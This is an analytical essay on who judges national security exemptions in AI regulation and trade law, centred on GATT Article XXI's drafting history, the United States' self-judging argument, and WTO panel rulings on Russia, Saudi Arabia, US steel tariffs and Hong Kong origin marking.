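# Limiting Self-Judging National Security Exemptions in AI Regulation

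## Security exceptions and the question of who judges them

A national security exemption frees a government from a legal rule when the government acts to protect the security of the state. Trade and investment treaties have contained such exemptions for decades, and most AI laws and treaties now contain them too. Few of the AI texts specify which body decides whether an activity qualifies.

That gap matters once a government relies on the exemption. Suppose a law requires every public body to test and register any AI system that recognises faces, but exempts national security. An interior ministry uses such a system on crowds at a series of demonstrations without registering it, and cites the exemption when a civil liberties group complains. The ministry may have intelligence about a planned attack, or it may be using the exemption to avoid registration. If the ministry decides whether the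 exemption applies, the law binds it only when it chooses. If a court decides, judges with no background in intelligence work have to assess a threat that they may not be able to see in full.

Trade lawyers have argued over the same problem since 1947, when the United States and 22 other governments concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The treaty limits tariffs and other trade barriers but allows measures that a state takes for its security, and it does not state outright who judges whether a measure qualifies. It is now part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which began work in 1995. Lawyers call a clause self-judging if the state relying on it decides, wholly or partly, whether it applies, and they call a dispute justiciable if a court or tribunal can decide it.

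### Exceptions and exclusions

A carve-out is any provision that frees security activity from a rule, and it can take two forms. A security exception, such as the one in the GATT, excuses a breach. The rule applies to a ministry and the ministry has broken it, but the exception makes the conduct lawful because it protected security. A scope exclusion puts security activity outside the law from the start, so no breach arises. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

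The choice affects who has to prove what. The trade lawyer James Bacchus, in a 2022 paper for the Cato Institute, describes the GATT clause as an affirmative defence. A state pleads it only after another state has brought a complaint, and must then prove that it qualifies. Under an exclusion, the complainant must first show that the law covers the activity. The facts needed to show this (what the system does, who runs it and for what purpose) are mostly in the government's own files.

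Henckels (2018) writes in *Should Investment Treaties Contain Public Policy Exceptions?* that a state is presumed to have complied with the law if its conduct falls outside the scope of an obligation, whereas a state that pleads a defence has to justify conduct that would otherwise be unlawful. Henckels notes that governments may also find a scope exclusion easier to explain at home, because it avoids even a provisional finding of breach.

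An exclusion also makes it less likely that a case reaches a court. A regulator has powers only over the activity its statute covers, so it may have no right to demand documents about an excluded system, and a person harmed by that system cannot plead a breach of the statute. A court can still interpret the words that mark the boundary and find that a system is regulated, so not every exclusion is self-judging. But someone has to bring the case and produce evidence, and the duties that usually generate evidence, such as registration and record-keeping, are part of the law that does not apply. Some provisions expressly bar claims. Henckels cites the trade agreement between Australia and Singapore, under which "no claim may be brought" over certain tobacco control measures.

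The wording of a provision does not always show which kind it is. Henckels argues that exceptions in investment treaties should, as a starting point, be read as limits on the scope of the obligations, which would give them much the same effect as exclusions. Five tribunals that heard investors' claims against Argentina appear to have treated the security exception in its investment treaty with the United States as a defence. No investment tribunal had explained how it chose between the two readings. It is therefore safer for drafters to state in the text who bears the burden of proof.

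### The text of Article XXI

The GATT's security exception is Article XXI. In the WTO's published text, it opens with "Nothing in this Agreement shall be construed", and three clauses complete the sentence.

Under clause (a), no state has to furnish information if it considers disclosure contrary to its "essential security interests". The clause does not require the state to be acting in any particular circumstances. It also complicates any dispute about the rest of the article, because a state can ask a tribunal to accept its security claim while withholding the proof. Russia came close to this in a dispute with Ukraine over the transit of goods. According to the panel's report, reprinted in part in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), Russia described the emergency as a "hypothetical question" to avoid introducing information that it could not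 disclose.

Clause (b) has caused most of the argument. It lets a state protect its essential security interests by any action "which it considers necessary", provided that the action fits one of three listed circumstances:

- the action relates to fissionable materials, the fuel of nuclear reactors and weapons, or to the materials from which they come;
- the action relates to traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war, or to traffic in other goods and materials that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment;
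- the state takes the action in time of war or other emergency in international relations.

A measure needs to fall under only one of these headings. The nuclear and arms headings apply even in peacetime, but only to measures on those subjects. The emergency heading covers goods of every kind, but its use depends on when the state acts. *The Use and Abuse of the National Security Exception* (Van den Bossche and Akpofure, 2020) identifies the emergency heading as the part of the article that raises the most concern about abuse.

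Clause (c) permits action that a state takes to meet its peace and security obligations under the United Nations Charter. The obvious example is a trade embargo ordered by the Security Council. The clause omits the words "it considers", so whether the Charter obligation exists looks like an ordinary legal question.

Clause (b) is hard to interpret partly because its grammar leaves unclear how much of the sentence "which it considers" governs. On the narrowest reading, the state judges only whether its measure is necessary. A wider reading also lets the state define its essential security interests. The widest also lets it decide whether the listed circumstances exist, which would make it the only judge of whether there is an emergency. The United States has long defended a reading that leaves a tribunal nothing to decide. The neighbouring Article XX, on general exceptions, does not have this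 ambiguity because it allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" without mentioning what the state considers. It also forbids states to apply these measures as a disguised restriction on trade.

Governments left open the question of who judges security exceptions for almost seventy years. According to Van den Bossche and Akpofure, they seldom invoked Article XXI, and when they did, they tended to keep adjudicators from ruling on it. In a 1980s dispute over American trade measures against Nicaragua, the parties excluded the article from the panel's terms of reference. The first in a series of seven security cases came in September 2016, with Ukraine's complaint against Russia.

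By then the wording had spread well beyond trade in goods. The WTO agreements on services and intellectual property contain nearly the same clause, and Van den Bossche and Akpofure count 291 regional and preferential trade agreements with some kind of national security exception. Unlike the GATT article, the services agreement requires members to inform the WTO's Council for Trade in Services "to the fullest extent possible" of most measures they take under the exception, and again when they end them.

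### Four degrees of review

A standard of review sets how closely a court examines someone else's decision. Four degrees of scrutiny cover most of the range for security claims.

| Degree of review | What a court would ask |
|---|---|
| None | Has the state invoked the clause? |
| Good faith | Is the security claim sincere, or is it a pretext for something else? |
| Listed circumstances, checked objectively | Did the war, the arms traffic or another situation named in the clause exist in fact? |
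| Full necessity review | Did the state need this measure, or would a less restrictive one have served? |

Some treaties rule out review altogether. Schill (2011), in *Self Judging Clauses in International Dispute Settlement*, quotes an economic agreement between India and Singapore that makes decisions based on security considerations "non-justiciable" and bars any arbitral tribunal from reviewing their merits. Non-justiciability differs in principle from a lack of jurisdiction. A tribunal without jurisdiction cannot hear the dispute at all, whereas a tribunal with jurisdiction may still be unable to make a finding on a particular subject. Van den Bossche and Akpofure observe that the difference often matters little in practice, since the complainant gets no ruling either way.

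In good-faith review, a tribunal leaves the judgment to the state and looks for signs of abuse. WTO panels derive a minimum check from this, the plausibility test, which requires that the measure not be implausible as a way to protect the interest the state has named. The interior ministry in the earlier example would pass easily if it cited a bomb threat and its unregistered system used cameras in a railway station, but it would struggle if the system graded school essays.

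A court can check objectively whether a listed circumstance existed, often from public evidence, without forming an opinion about strategy or motive. The state's own belief does not decide the question. This check works only if the drafters listed definite circumstances, and an AI law that simply exempts "national security" lists none.

A court examines the government's reasoning most closely when it reviews necessity. It might ask why the ministry could not have entered its system in a confidential part of the register. Some treaties leave room for this review by omitting self-judging language. The investment treaty between Argentina and the United States, for example, allows "measures necessary for" a party's essential security interests without adding that the party itself must consider them necessary.

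A single clause can combine several of these degrees, because a different one can apply to each element. The panel in the Russian transit case read Article XXI(b) this way in 2019. It determined for itself that an emergency existed, reviewed whether Russia had acted in good faith in naming its interests and linking the measures to them, and left Russia to judge whether the measures were necessary. It is therefore of little use to call a clause "self-judging" without specifying which elements the state judges.

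### How WTO disputes run, and how an appeal blocks them

A WTO dispute starts with consultations between the governments. If these fail, the complainant can ask for a panel of three people, or five if both sides agree, who take no instructions from any government. Under the WTO's dispute rules, the panel makes an "objective assessment" of the facts and the law, and if it finds a breach, it recommends that the state bring the measure into conformity. The Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, must adopt the panel's report within 60 days unless a party appeals or the members decide by consensus to reject it. Adoption makes the report binding, and it is almost automatic because the winning side would have to join a consensus to reject. In the transit case, Ukraine asked for consultations in September 2016 and the panel was set up in March 2017. Neither side appealed, and the body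 adopted the report on 26 April 2019.

An appeal goes to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven members, three of whom hear each case and rule only on points of law. Until the appeal ends, the Dispute Settlement Body cannot consider the panel's report for adoption. This rule did little harm while appeals ended within the 90-day limit set by the dispute rules. But the United States refused to agree to new appointments, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear a case. According to *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), guaranteed access to binding, two-tier dispute settlement was lost on 11 December 2019.

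Since then, a state that loses before a panel has been able to appeal to a tribunal that has no judges, so the panel's report remains unadopted. Saudi Arabia did this in 2020 after a panel rejected part of its security defence in a dispute with Qatar over intellectual property. States also use the tactic outside security cases. *Into the Void* (Naidu 2026) describes how the United States appealed a January 2026 ruling against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, with the same result.

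Other governments have not managed to fill the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start choosing new judges. The United States again declined. It holds that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that the WTO agreements do not contain, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Members are discussing whether to make panel reports final. Some have joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators hear appeals in place of the Appellate Body. It covers only disputes between participants, so a complainant cannot use it against a state that has not joined.

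## The wording of self-judging clauses and the argument that only the state can decide

The United States has made the fullest case for complete self-judgment, mostly in defence of its steel tariffs. In March 2018 it imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the government to restrict imports that threaten to impair national security. Several governments, including Turkey and Norway, complained to the WTO. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) argued in its *First Written Submission of the United States of America* (2019), filed in the Turkish case, that the panel should record that the United States had invoked Article XXI and make no other finding.

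In USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021), from the Norwegian case, the United States does not deny jurisdiction and accepts that a panel must assess the matter objectively. But it argues that this assessment consists of reading the clause, seeing that it leaves the decision to the state, and noting that the state has invoked it.

### What "considers" governs

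USTR bases its textual argument on the dictionary meaning of "considers", which it takes to be "regards in a certain light". On that reading, the test under Article XXI(b) is how the acting state regards its own measure, and a panel that asked whether the measure was really necessary would be applying a different test. The word "its" before "essential security interests" supports the same reading, since a country's interests depend on its circumstances and on how it perceives danger.

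Other WTO provisions support this reading, at least for necessity. Panels review necessity under Article XX, which lacks the words "it considers". USTR's best example is Article 26.1 of the WTO's dispute rules, which applies only where a party "considers and a panel or the Appellate Body determines" that certain conditions hold. The negotiators knew how to require a panel's determination in addition to the party's own, but they did not do so in Article XXI.

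Article 22.3 of the same rules is less helpful to the United States. It lets a state that has won a case retaliate under a different agreement "if that party considers" that retaliating under the agreement that was breached would be impracticable or ineffective. Arbitrators in a dispute over bananas reviewed that judgment despite this wording. USTR answers that Article 22.3 first requires the party to apply certain principles, which the arbitrators could enforce, whereas Article XXI(b) contains no such requirement.

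None of this applies to the listed circumstances of nuclear materials, arms traffic, and war or other emergency. To bring those under the state's judgment, the United States Trade Representative (USTR) argues that everything from "which it considers necessary" to the end of each heading is a single relative clause describing the action, so the state's view governs the whole clause. On this reading, a state could act whenever it considers that an emergency exists and that its measure is necessary.

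Norway read the sentence as placing two separate conditions on the word "action". The state must consider the action necessary, and the action must also fall under one of the headings. The emergency heading fits this reading better, because states take actions, not interests, "in time of war". USTR agreed that those words describe the action. In its 2019 submission, it paraphrased the provision to show what the drafters meant, as protecting a state's right to take, in time of war or other emergency, any action which it considers necessary. This paraphrase supports Norway's reading, because it puts the emergency before "which it considers" and outside the clause that those words open.

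In the Spanish text, which is as authentic as the English, the adjectives agree with the word for measures and not the word for interests, so all three headings qualify the action. This conflicted with USTR's earlier argument that the nuclear and arms headings describe interests. By 2021 USTR accepted that attaching all three headings to the action best reconciled the languages, but it maintained that the text still formed a single relative clause. The English grammar allows this, and even the panel in the Russian transit case, which rejected the American argument in 2019, accepted that the words could have that meaning.

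The panel objected that the list would then serve no purpose, because if a state decides for itself whether there is an emergency, the drafters could have ended the sentence at "essential security interests". USTR replies that a rule can have meaning even if no tribunal tests compliance with it. In its view, the list guides governments and may lead them not to invoke the article. That is a fair point about international law, much of which binds states over which no court has jurisdiction.

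The claim that the headings guide a state's judgment is harder to accept alongside the rest of the American case. USTR also argued that a state need not identify the heading it relies on or give any reasons, so other governments cannot tell whether it followed the guidance. USTR was also inconsistent about what the guidance is. It first argued that the nuclear and arms headings do not confine a state to those interests, and later that the three circumstances are exhaustive.

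### What the drafters wanted in 1947

The clause comes from negotiations on a charter for an International Trade Organization (ITO), which was never created. Governments drafted the GATT alongside the charter and copied much of the charter's text into it. Pinchis-Paulsen, who studied the archives, describes the United States as the main architect of the security exception, so American documents are unusually important for interpreting it.

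The first American draft, from 1946, was not self-judging. As USTR recounts, it listed security among twelve exceptions, without the word "considers". It also let states take "any justiciable issue" about the security clauses to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, once the ITO's members had ruled. A March 1947 draft still subjected security measures to the same ban on disguised trade restrictions as health measures.

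In May 1947 the United States changed course and proposed a separate article for security, without that ban. In early July it added the words "which it may consider to be necessary", and by the end of the month the negotiators had settled on "which it considers necessary". USTR reasonably concludes that the drafters chose these words deliberately and reserved them for security. An American document of September 1947, quoted in *More GATT Article XXI Negotiating History* (2018), explains that members could apply the exceptions "as they themselves determine".

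In the best-known exchange, in Geneva on 24 July 1947, the Dutch delegate asked what "essential security interests" meant and worried about "a very big loophole". John Leddy replied for the United States that the Americans had recognised "a great danger of having too wide an exception", according to the transcript in *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018). He said a clause covering any measure related to security interests "would permit anything under the sun", so the Americans had tried to protect real security interests while limiting the exception as far as they could.

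The United Nations' *Corrigendum to Verbatim Report of Thirty-third Meeting of Commission A* (1947) corrected the first transcript, which had garbled the reason for the limit. The Americans wanted to stop governments from using the exception to protect their industries. Tariffs on imported steel come close to the abuse Leddy had in mind, although the United States maintains that its steel industry is itself a security interest.

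Leddy's answer also partly supports the other side. In wartime, Leddy said, nobody would question a member's right "to determine for itself" what its security interests are. The chairman thought that the atmosphere inside the new organisation would be the only effective guarantee against abuse. Asked about redress, the American delegate replied that other members could not claim a violation of the charter but could seek a remedy for the benefits they had lost. Australia withdrew its reservation because of that assurance. Trade lawyers call a claim of this kind a non-violation complaint, and USTR argues that the drafters meant it to replace any ruling on breach. A working party took a similar view in January 1948. It described a security measure taken during a war or a comparable international crisis as "entirely consistent with the Charter", though it assumed in this example that the crisis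 was real.

An internal American memorandum is the most direct evidence on who decides whether a measure relates to a listed subject. A military representative named Neff wanted the clause to cover any action that a state "may consider to relate to" the listed subjects. Seymour Rubin, the delegation's legal adviser, wrote on 14 July 1947 that this would make any justification unchallengeable, "however far-fetched". He acknowledged that the delegation's own wording might not offer as complete an escape, but thought it broad enough for any reasonable case. Under that wording, nobody could challenge the need for a measure that fell within a listed field.

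This is close to the division that the transit panel adopted in 2019, which left necessity to the state but kept the field open to review. USTR instead infers that the existing text already gave the state the whole decision, because most of the delegation had called Neff's additions "unnecessary". It also objects that a tribunal should not interpret a treaty from confidential papers that the other negotiators never saw, a position earlier tribunals have also taken. But this objection also weakens the September 1947 document, which records only the American view.

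The record therefore strongly supports the United States on necessity and, to some extent, on remedies. It gives much less support to the idea that a state may also decide whether a listed circumstance exists. *The First Generation of National Security Exceptions*, a chapter in a book on trade and investment treaties, similarly concludes from the wording, purpose and drafting history that the drafters never intended the discretion to be unlimited.

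### Forty years of practice

The United States also relies on government practice under the GATT before 1995. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was withholding export licences for political reasons. The United States invoked Article XXI, and 17 governments voted that it had not failed to carry out its obligations, with only Czechoslovakia against and three abstaining. The British delegate said that every country must have the final say on questions of its own security. USTR calls the vote a subsequent agreement on the meaning of the treaty, which a tribunal would have to take into account under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

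The one-sentence decision is weak support for reading Article XXI as self-judging. The governments rejected Czechoslovakia's contention without giving reasons, and they did not declare the article self-judging. They also voted on whether the United States had met its obligations, a question they could have declined to answer.

Governments stated their positions more clearly in later disputes. In 1961 Ghana defended a boycott of Portuguese goods by claiming to be "the sole judge" of what its security required, and no government at the meeting contradicted it. When the European Communities, Canada and Australia restricted trade with Argentina during the Falklands conflict in 1982, the Communities said that their action needed "neither notification, justification nor approval". Singapore and the United States agreed that the decision belonged to the acting state. Argentina and Brazil argued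 that the GATT could review the restrictions.

The GATT members responded to the Falklands dispute in 1982 with a joint decision that asked governments to inform one another of security measures as fully as possible and preserved the full GATT rights of every state affected. USTR points out that the preamble refers to situations in which governments "consider" that security is involved. The preservation of rights is at least as important, because it would include whatever right a state had to bring a complaint.

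The same argument came up again three years later, over the American embargo on Nicaragua. Most of the governments that USTR quotes accepted that a country defines its own security interests, though Sweden added that the United States had not shown the necessary prudence.

This practice shows that many governments doubted whether the GATT was the right place for security disputes, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed on a legal rule. USTR's own claim covers only the states that invoked the article, all of which, it says, described it as self-judging until the steel disputes. Those states had an interest in saying so, and the states they targeted tended to disagree. Positions also changed with circumstances. In 1986 the European Communities called Article XXI a "safety valve" that they did not want anyone to interpret, but in 2018 the European Union was among those that challenged the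 American steel tariffs.

### Information and mandate

USTR also makes a practical argument that does not depend on grammar. Article XXI(a) lets a state withhold security information, so a panel might have no facts on which to judge an emergency. USTR infers that the drafters cannot have meant panels to judge emergencies. It adds that whether a situation is serious, dangerous and in need of urgent action depends on a country's exposure and its tolerance for risk, which trade adjudicators are poorly placed to assess.

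Article XXI(a) allows a state to withhold secret information, but it does not provide that the state wins the case by doing so. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2*, a commentary on the steel dispute, points out that WTO members have no common understanding of how the right to withhold information affects the burden of proof. In the cases the commentary reviews, the panels were able to rely largely on public facts, such as Russia's conflict with Ukraine and Saudi Arabia's decision to sever relations with Qatar.

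The steel case did not depend on secret information either. The United States had published its Commerce Department's reports on the effect of imports. It maintained that the panel could not review its decision, but argued in the alternative that those reports, together with G20 and OECD documents, showed it had taken the measures in an emergency. The panel found that they did not show an emergency.

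USTR also questions the WTO's mandate, arguing that governments created the organisation to deal with trade and that rulings on security would damage its credibility without settling the underlying conflict. The argument has some force, since a panel could hardly have ended the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. But the panel only had to interpret a clause of a trade agreement that members had placed under the dispute rules, and those rules contain no exclusion for Article XXI. The mandate argument is stronger against a tribunal that judges whether a security measure was wise than against one that checks whether a war was under way.

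The information problem is also likely to be worse for digital threats. Garg, a trade adviser at the Commonwealth Secretariat, explains in *The National Security Exception in International Trade and Cybersecurity* that evidence about cyberattacks may be highly confidential or scarce, and that a tribunal would struggle to tell when a threat had become grave enough to count as an emergency.

### "Necessary" and "it considers necessary"

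The ICJ's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States showed how much can depend on the word "considers". Nicaragua had sued over US support for armed rebels, the mining of Nicaraguan ports and the US trade embargo. Part of its claim rested on a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation between the two countries, which included a security exception for measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests.

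In *Nicaragua v. United States* the court held that it could decide whether measures fell within this exception. It reasoned that the 1956 treaty covered "necessary" measures, whereas Article XXI of the GATT covers action that a state "considers necessary", so necessity under the treaty was not purely for the state to judge. The court found that the US embargo was not necessary and breached the treaty. The United States had criticised Nicaragua's policies for four years, and the court had no evidence that they had become a threat to essential security interests in May 1985.

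The GATT panel that considered the same embargo that year could not make such a finding, but the immediate reason was its restricted terms of reference. The ICJ's comparison supports the United States on necessity because it implies that the word "considers" limits a court's power of review, but it does not establish by how much. The court was not applying the GATT and had no reason to decide who judges whether the listed circumstances exist.

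### Newer treaties drop the list

Later American agreements leave out the list, which avoids the argument about it. Article 32.2 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, permits measures that a party "considers necessary" to protect its own essential security interests. It does not mention war, arms traffic or emergencies. Article 29.2 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, uses the same formula. The United States helped negotiate that text before withdrawing in 2017.

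Article 32.2, the USMCA's security clause, does not remove a panel's jurisdiction, and a panel could still ask whether a government invoking the clause sincerely held the view it claimed. Garg therefore goes further than the wording in classing the clause as wholly self-judging and concluding that an affected state could not take the matter to a tribunal. In some treaties, the United States has ruled out even a review of sincerity. A footnote to the security clause of its trade agreement with Peru provides that if a party invokes the clause, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies".

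Other governments have kept a list and updated it. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), whose members include China, Japan and Australia, adds a heading for protecting critical public infrastructure such as communications, power and water. A state can rely on this heading in peacetime. The treaty of the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc led by Russia, leaves out "considers" and allows restrictions on trade in goods where the restrictions are "necessary for" defence and security and are not disguised protectionism.

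| Treaty | Wording | What a tribunal can decide |
|---|---|---|
| United States–Nicaragua, 1956 | "necessary to protect" essential security interests | Whether the measure was necessary |
| GATT, Article XXI(b) | "which it considers necessary", with three listed circumstances | Whether a listed circumstance existed; on the American view, nothing |
| RCEP, Article 17.13 | The GATT wording, with critical infrastructure added to the list | Whether a listed circumstance existed, including one that applies in peacetime |
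| USMCA, Article 32.2; CPTPP, Article 29.2 | "it considers necessary", with no list | At most, whether the state sincerely holds that view |
| United States–Peru, Article 22.2 | The same, with a footnote binding the tribunal | Nothing, once a party invokes the clause |

These clauses matter for AI because the agreements that contain them also regulate software and data. The USMCA's digital trade chapter forbids governments from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling foreign software. A regulator may still require the code for a specific investigation or inspection. The chapter also restricts bans on cross-border data transfers and requirements to keep computing facilities in the country. The CPTPP has similar rules on data and a narrower one on source code. The 2019 digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan also protects algorithms.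 The security clauses in that agreement and in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, do not list the circumstances in which they apply.

Suppose a USMCA government requires every foreign developer to hand over the source code of an AI model before selling it. This would ordinarily break the agreement's source code rule, but the government says it needs to check the models for hidden functions that a hostile state could use. Under a clause like the GATT's, the developer's home state could ask which listed circumstance applied, and outside a war or an international emergency the government might be unable to name one. The home state could not raise that objection under Article 32.2, because the article doesn't list any circumstances. It would also cover a ban on a foreign AI service, or an order to keep training data inside the country,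 even if the main beneficiary were a domestic competitor.

One reasonable argument for dropping the list is that software weaknesses can be exploited at any time, not only in an emergency. Garg notes that protection against cyberattacks has to be continuous, which fits badly with a clause limited to a "time of war". A heading for infrastructure, as in the RCEP, meets part of that need and still gives a tribunal something to check. But the RCEP's negotiators wrote a separate exception for data transfers in the chapter on electronic commerce. It lets each state restrict transfers as it considers necessary for its essential security interests, and adds that other parties shall not dispute such measures.

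## Listed circumstances as a limit a court can check

Between 2019 and 2022, WTO panels ruled on seven complaints against governments that defended their measures as a response to an emergency in international relations. Each panel decided for itself whether the emergency existed, regardless of the government's view. The panels found emergencies between Russia and Ukraine and between Saudi Arabia and Qatar, but none in the disputes over American measures on steel, aluminium and goods from Hong Kong.

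### Russia and Ukraine, 2019

After its government changed in February 2014, Ukraine chose economic integration with the European Union over membership of the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union. Russia occupied Crimea, fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine, and several countries imposed sanctions on Russia. In January 2016, Russia stopped Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan from crossing its border with Ukraine by road or rail. The goods had to enter Russia from Belarus, under seal and with registration cards, and from July Russia banned the transit of some goods.

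Seventeen other members joined the case as third parties, according to the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). The outcome depended on the emergency. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* reports the panel's view that, without an emergency, Ukraine would have made a prima facie case that Russia had broken the GATT's transit rules.

Besides arguing that the list would otherwise serve no purpose, the panel reasoned from the nature of the listed circumstances, in passages reproduced by Weiler and colleagues. Whether a war exists is a question of fact (paragraph 7.71), and whether a state acted "in time of" war or emergency depends on dates (7.70). The panel added that trade commitments would offer no security if a state could escape them by "a mere expression of the unilateral will" (7.79). It concluded that a measure must objectively meet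 the requirements of one of the headings (7.82).

"Emergency" is a much vaguer word than "war", so the panel had to define it. It treated war as one example of a larger category and inferred the kind of interest at stake from the neighbouring headings on nuclear materials and arms. At paragraph 7.76 it listed four situations that qualify: armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", and general instability in or around a state. Even urgent political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they give rise to defence or military interests, or law and public order interests (7.75).

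Russia had described its emergency only in outline, but the panel accepted that it was referring to a publicly known situation (paragraph 7.119). The panel found that this was an emergency because the UN General Assembly had recognised by December 2016 that it involved armed conflict, and other countries had imposed sanctions over it (7.122). Because the panel declined to consider who was responsible (7.121), Russia could rely on an emergency that its own occupation of Crimea had helped to create.

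When the members adopted the report, the United States objected that Russia had offered no real defence and that the panel had made Russia's case for it. That is a fair complaint about the burden of proof, but the dispute also shows that an objective test can work when a government refuses to cooperate, provided that outsiders can see the emergency.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar, 2020

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism and interfering in its neighbours' affairs. The United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt took similar action. Two months later a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ began showing programmes that belonged to beIN, a sports and entertainment company based in Doha. Saudi measures against showing sympathy for Qatar prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to sue, and the Saudi authorities did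 not prosecute the pirates. Qatar complained under the WTO's intellectual property agreement.

Both governments accepted the 2019 definition, and the panel applied it. It found "heightened tension or crisis" between the two countries (para. 7.257) and agreed with Saudi Arabia that breaking off all ties could be "the ultimate State expression" of an emergency (para. 7.259). Qatar pointed out that the two governments still cooperated in some international bodies, but the panel did not think this ended the emergency (para. 7.266).

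Qatar and Japan called the Saudi argument circular, since a state could create its own emergency by breaking off relations and then use the emergency to justify the break. The panel replied that no single fact was decisive. It also relied on the history of the quarrel, the similar steps taken by other states and the seriousness of the accusations, without deciding whether the accusations were true (7.263). This only partly answers the objection, because most of the evidence came from Saudi Arabia and the governments acting with it. A better answer is that cutting every tie with a neighbour harms the state that does it, so a government is unlikely to do so just to protect a pirate broadcaster.

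The emergency did not justify all of the Saudi measures. Panels apply the plausibility test only after they have found an emergency, and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute beoutQ did not pass it.

### Steel and aluminium, December 2022

In 2018 the United States set tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, and 50% on Turkish steel. The government wanted American plants to run at more than 80% of capacity, the level at which it thought the industries could survive. Steel plants were running at less than 75% and aluminium plants at less than 45%. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought separate complaints. The same three panellists heard all four and issued nearly identical reports on 9 December 2022.

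According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2*, the United States defined an emergency as a situation of danger or conflict in political or economic contact between nations that arises unexpectedly and requires urgent attention. The definition expressly included commercial and trade relations, so a glut of steel on the world market could qualify. The United States argued that excess capacity, led by China, was ruining domestic producers, that talks among steel-producing nations had failed, and that the damage might be hard to reverse.

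*The National Security Exception at the WTO* (Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, 2024) traces the WTO panel's reasoning through the Swiss report. The panel looked for a situation whose effect on international relations was comparable to war in gravity or severity (paragraph 7.157). Evidence about the state of the American industry did not meet that standard because it described a domestic problem (7.160–7.161). The international evidence showed governments' shared concern about excess capacity as an economic problem. The G7 leaders, for example, had stressed the "urgent need to avoid excess capacity" in a communiqué that covered many other economic subjects. In the Chinese case, the panel concluded that the evidence and arguments before it did not establish an emergency, and it recommended that the United States bring its measures into conformity.

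### Goods from Hong Kong, December 2022

In July 2020 President Trump declared by executive order that Hong Kong no longer had enough autonomy to justify treating it differently from the rest of China under certain American laws. Importers then had to mark goods made in Hong Kong as products of "China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained that the United States did not treat other members' goods this way. The United States replied that China's erosion of freedom and self-government in Hong Kong threatened American essential security.

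The WTO panel ruling in *United States – Origin Marking Requirement* (21 December 2022) contains the most detailed reading so far of "emergency in international relations". The panel began with the English dictionary meaning of "emergency", a serious situation requiring urgent action (paragraph 7.282). It then turned to the French and Spanish texts, which refer to grave international tension. A French dictionary defines "tension" as the state of something that threatens to break, and a Spanish one defines it as latent hostility between groups such as nations. From these, the panel concluded that the phrase means a situation "of the utmost gravity" that amounts to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations (paragraph 7.289).

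The panel found support in the words "war or other emergency". It reasoned that war is the ultimate breakdown in relations between states, so an emergency should affect those relations almost as severely, though it need not amount to war (7.295–7.297). The relations that break down need not be those of the acting state, since a war between two countries can create an emergency for a third. The panel also disagreed with the 2019 ruling by refusing to require that an emergency involve defence and military matters, though it expected that one normally would (7.301).

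The panel said it would examine how far relations had deteriorated, not why, so it did not need to judge whether the underlying accusations were true (para. 7.308). It compared the test to a thermometer, with friendly relations at one end and breakdown at the other. Most political tensions, even quite serious ones, are too far from breakdown to qualify (7.310–7.311). The acting state's own view counts as evidence but does not decide the question (7.309), and the state must explain more the further its situation is from war (7.312).

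The United States had declared a national emergency, and other governments had condemned events in Hong Kong. But Hong Kong still belonged to 24 international organisations separately from China and kept some bilateral agreements with the United States. American sanctions legislation expressly excluded restrictions on imports from Hong Kong, and goods newly marked "China" did not face different tariffs. The panel also saw no evidence of measures against China itself (7.354). It found that the situation had not reached "a threshold of requisite gravity", as quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Again Rejects WTO Ruling on National Security Grounds*.

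### How far the threshold moved

| Dispute | What the panel required | Emergency found? | What happened to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, transit (2019) | Armed or latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability, raising defence, military or public order interests (7.76) | Yes (7.123) | Members adopted it |
| Saudi Arabia, intellectual property (2020) | The 2019 definition, with severed ties as strong evidence (7.257–7.259) | Yes (7.268) | Saudi Arabia appealed, and the dispute ended with the appeal pending |
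| United States, steel and aluminium (2022) | Gravity comparable to war in its effect on international relations (7.157 in the Swiss case) | No | The United States appealed |
| United States, origin marking (2022) | Breakdown or near-breakdown in relations (7.306) | No (7.358) | The United States appealed |

The wording became stricter in 2022, but this probably did not decide either American case. The 2019 panel had already excluded economic conflicts that raise no defence or public order interests, which covers most of what the United States argued about steel. *If I were an Appellate Body. Post 1*, a commentary on the origin marking ruling, criticizes the panel for not asking whether Hong Kong would have satisfied the 2019 definition. The United States would have struggled to meet that definition too, because it did not clearly explain how the loss of freedoms in Hong Kong endangered its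 own defence or public order. The stricter wording matters more for a future case in which two states are in a dangerous confrontation but still trade and talk.

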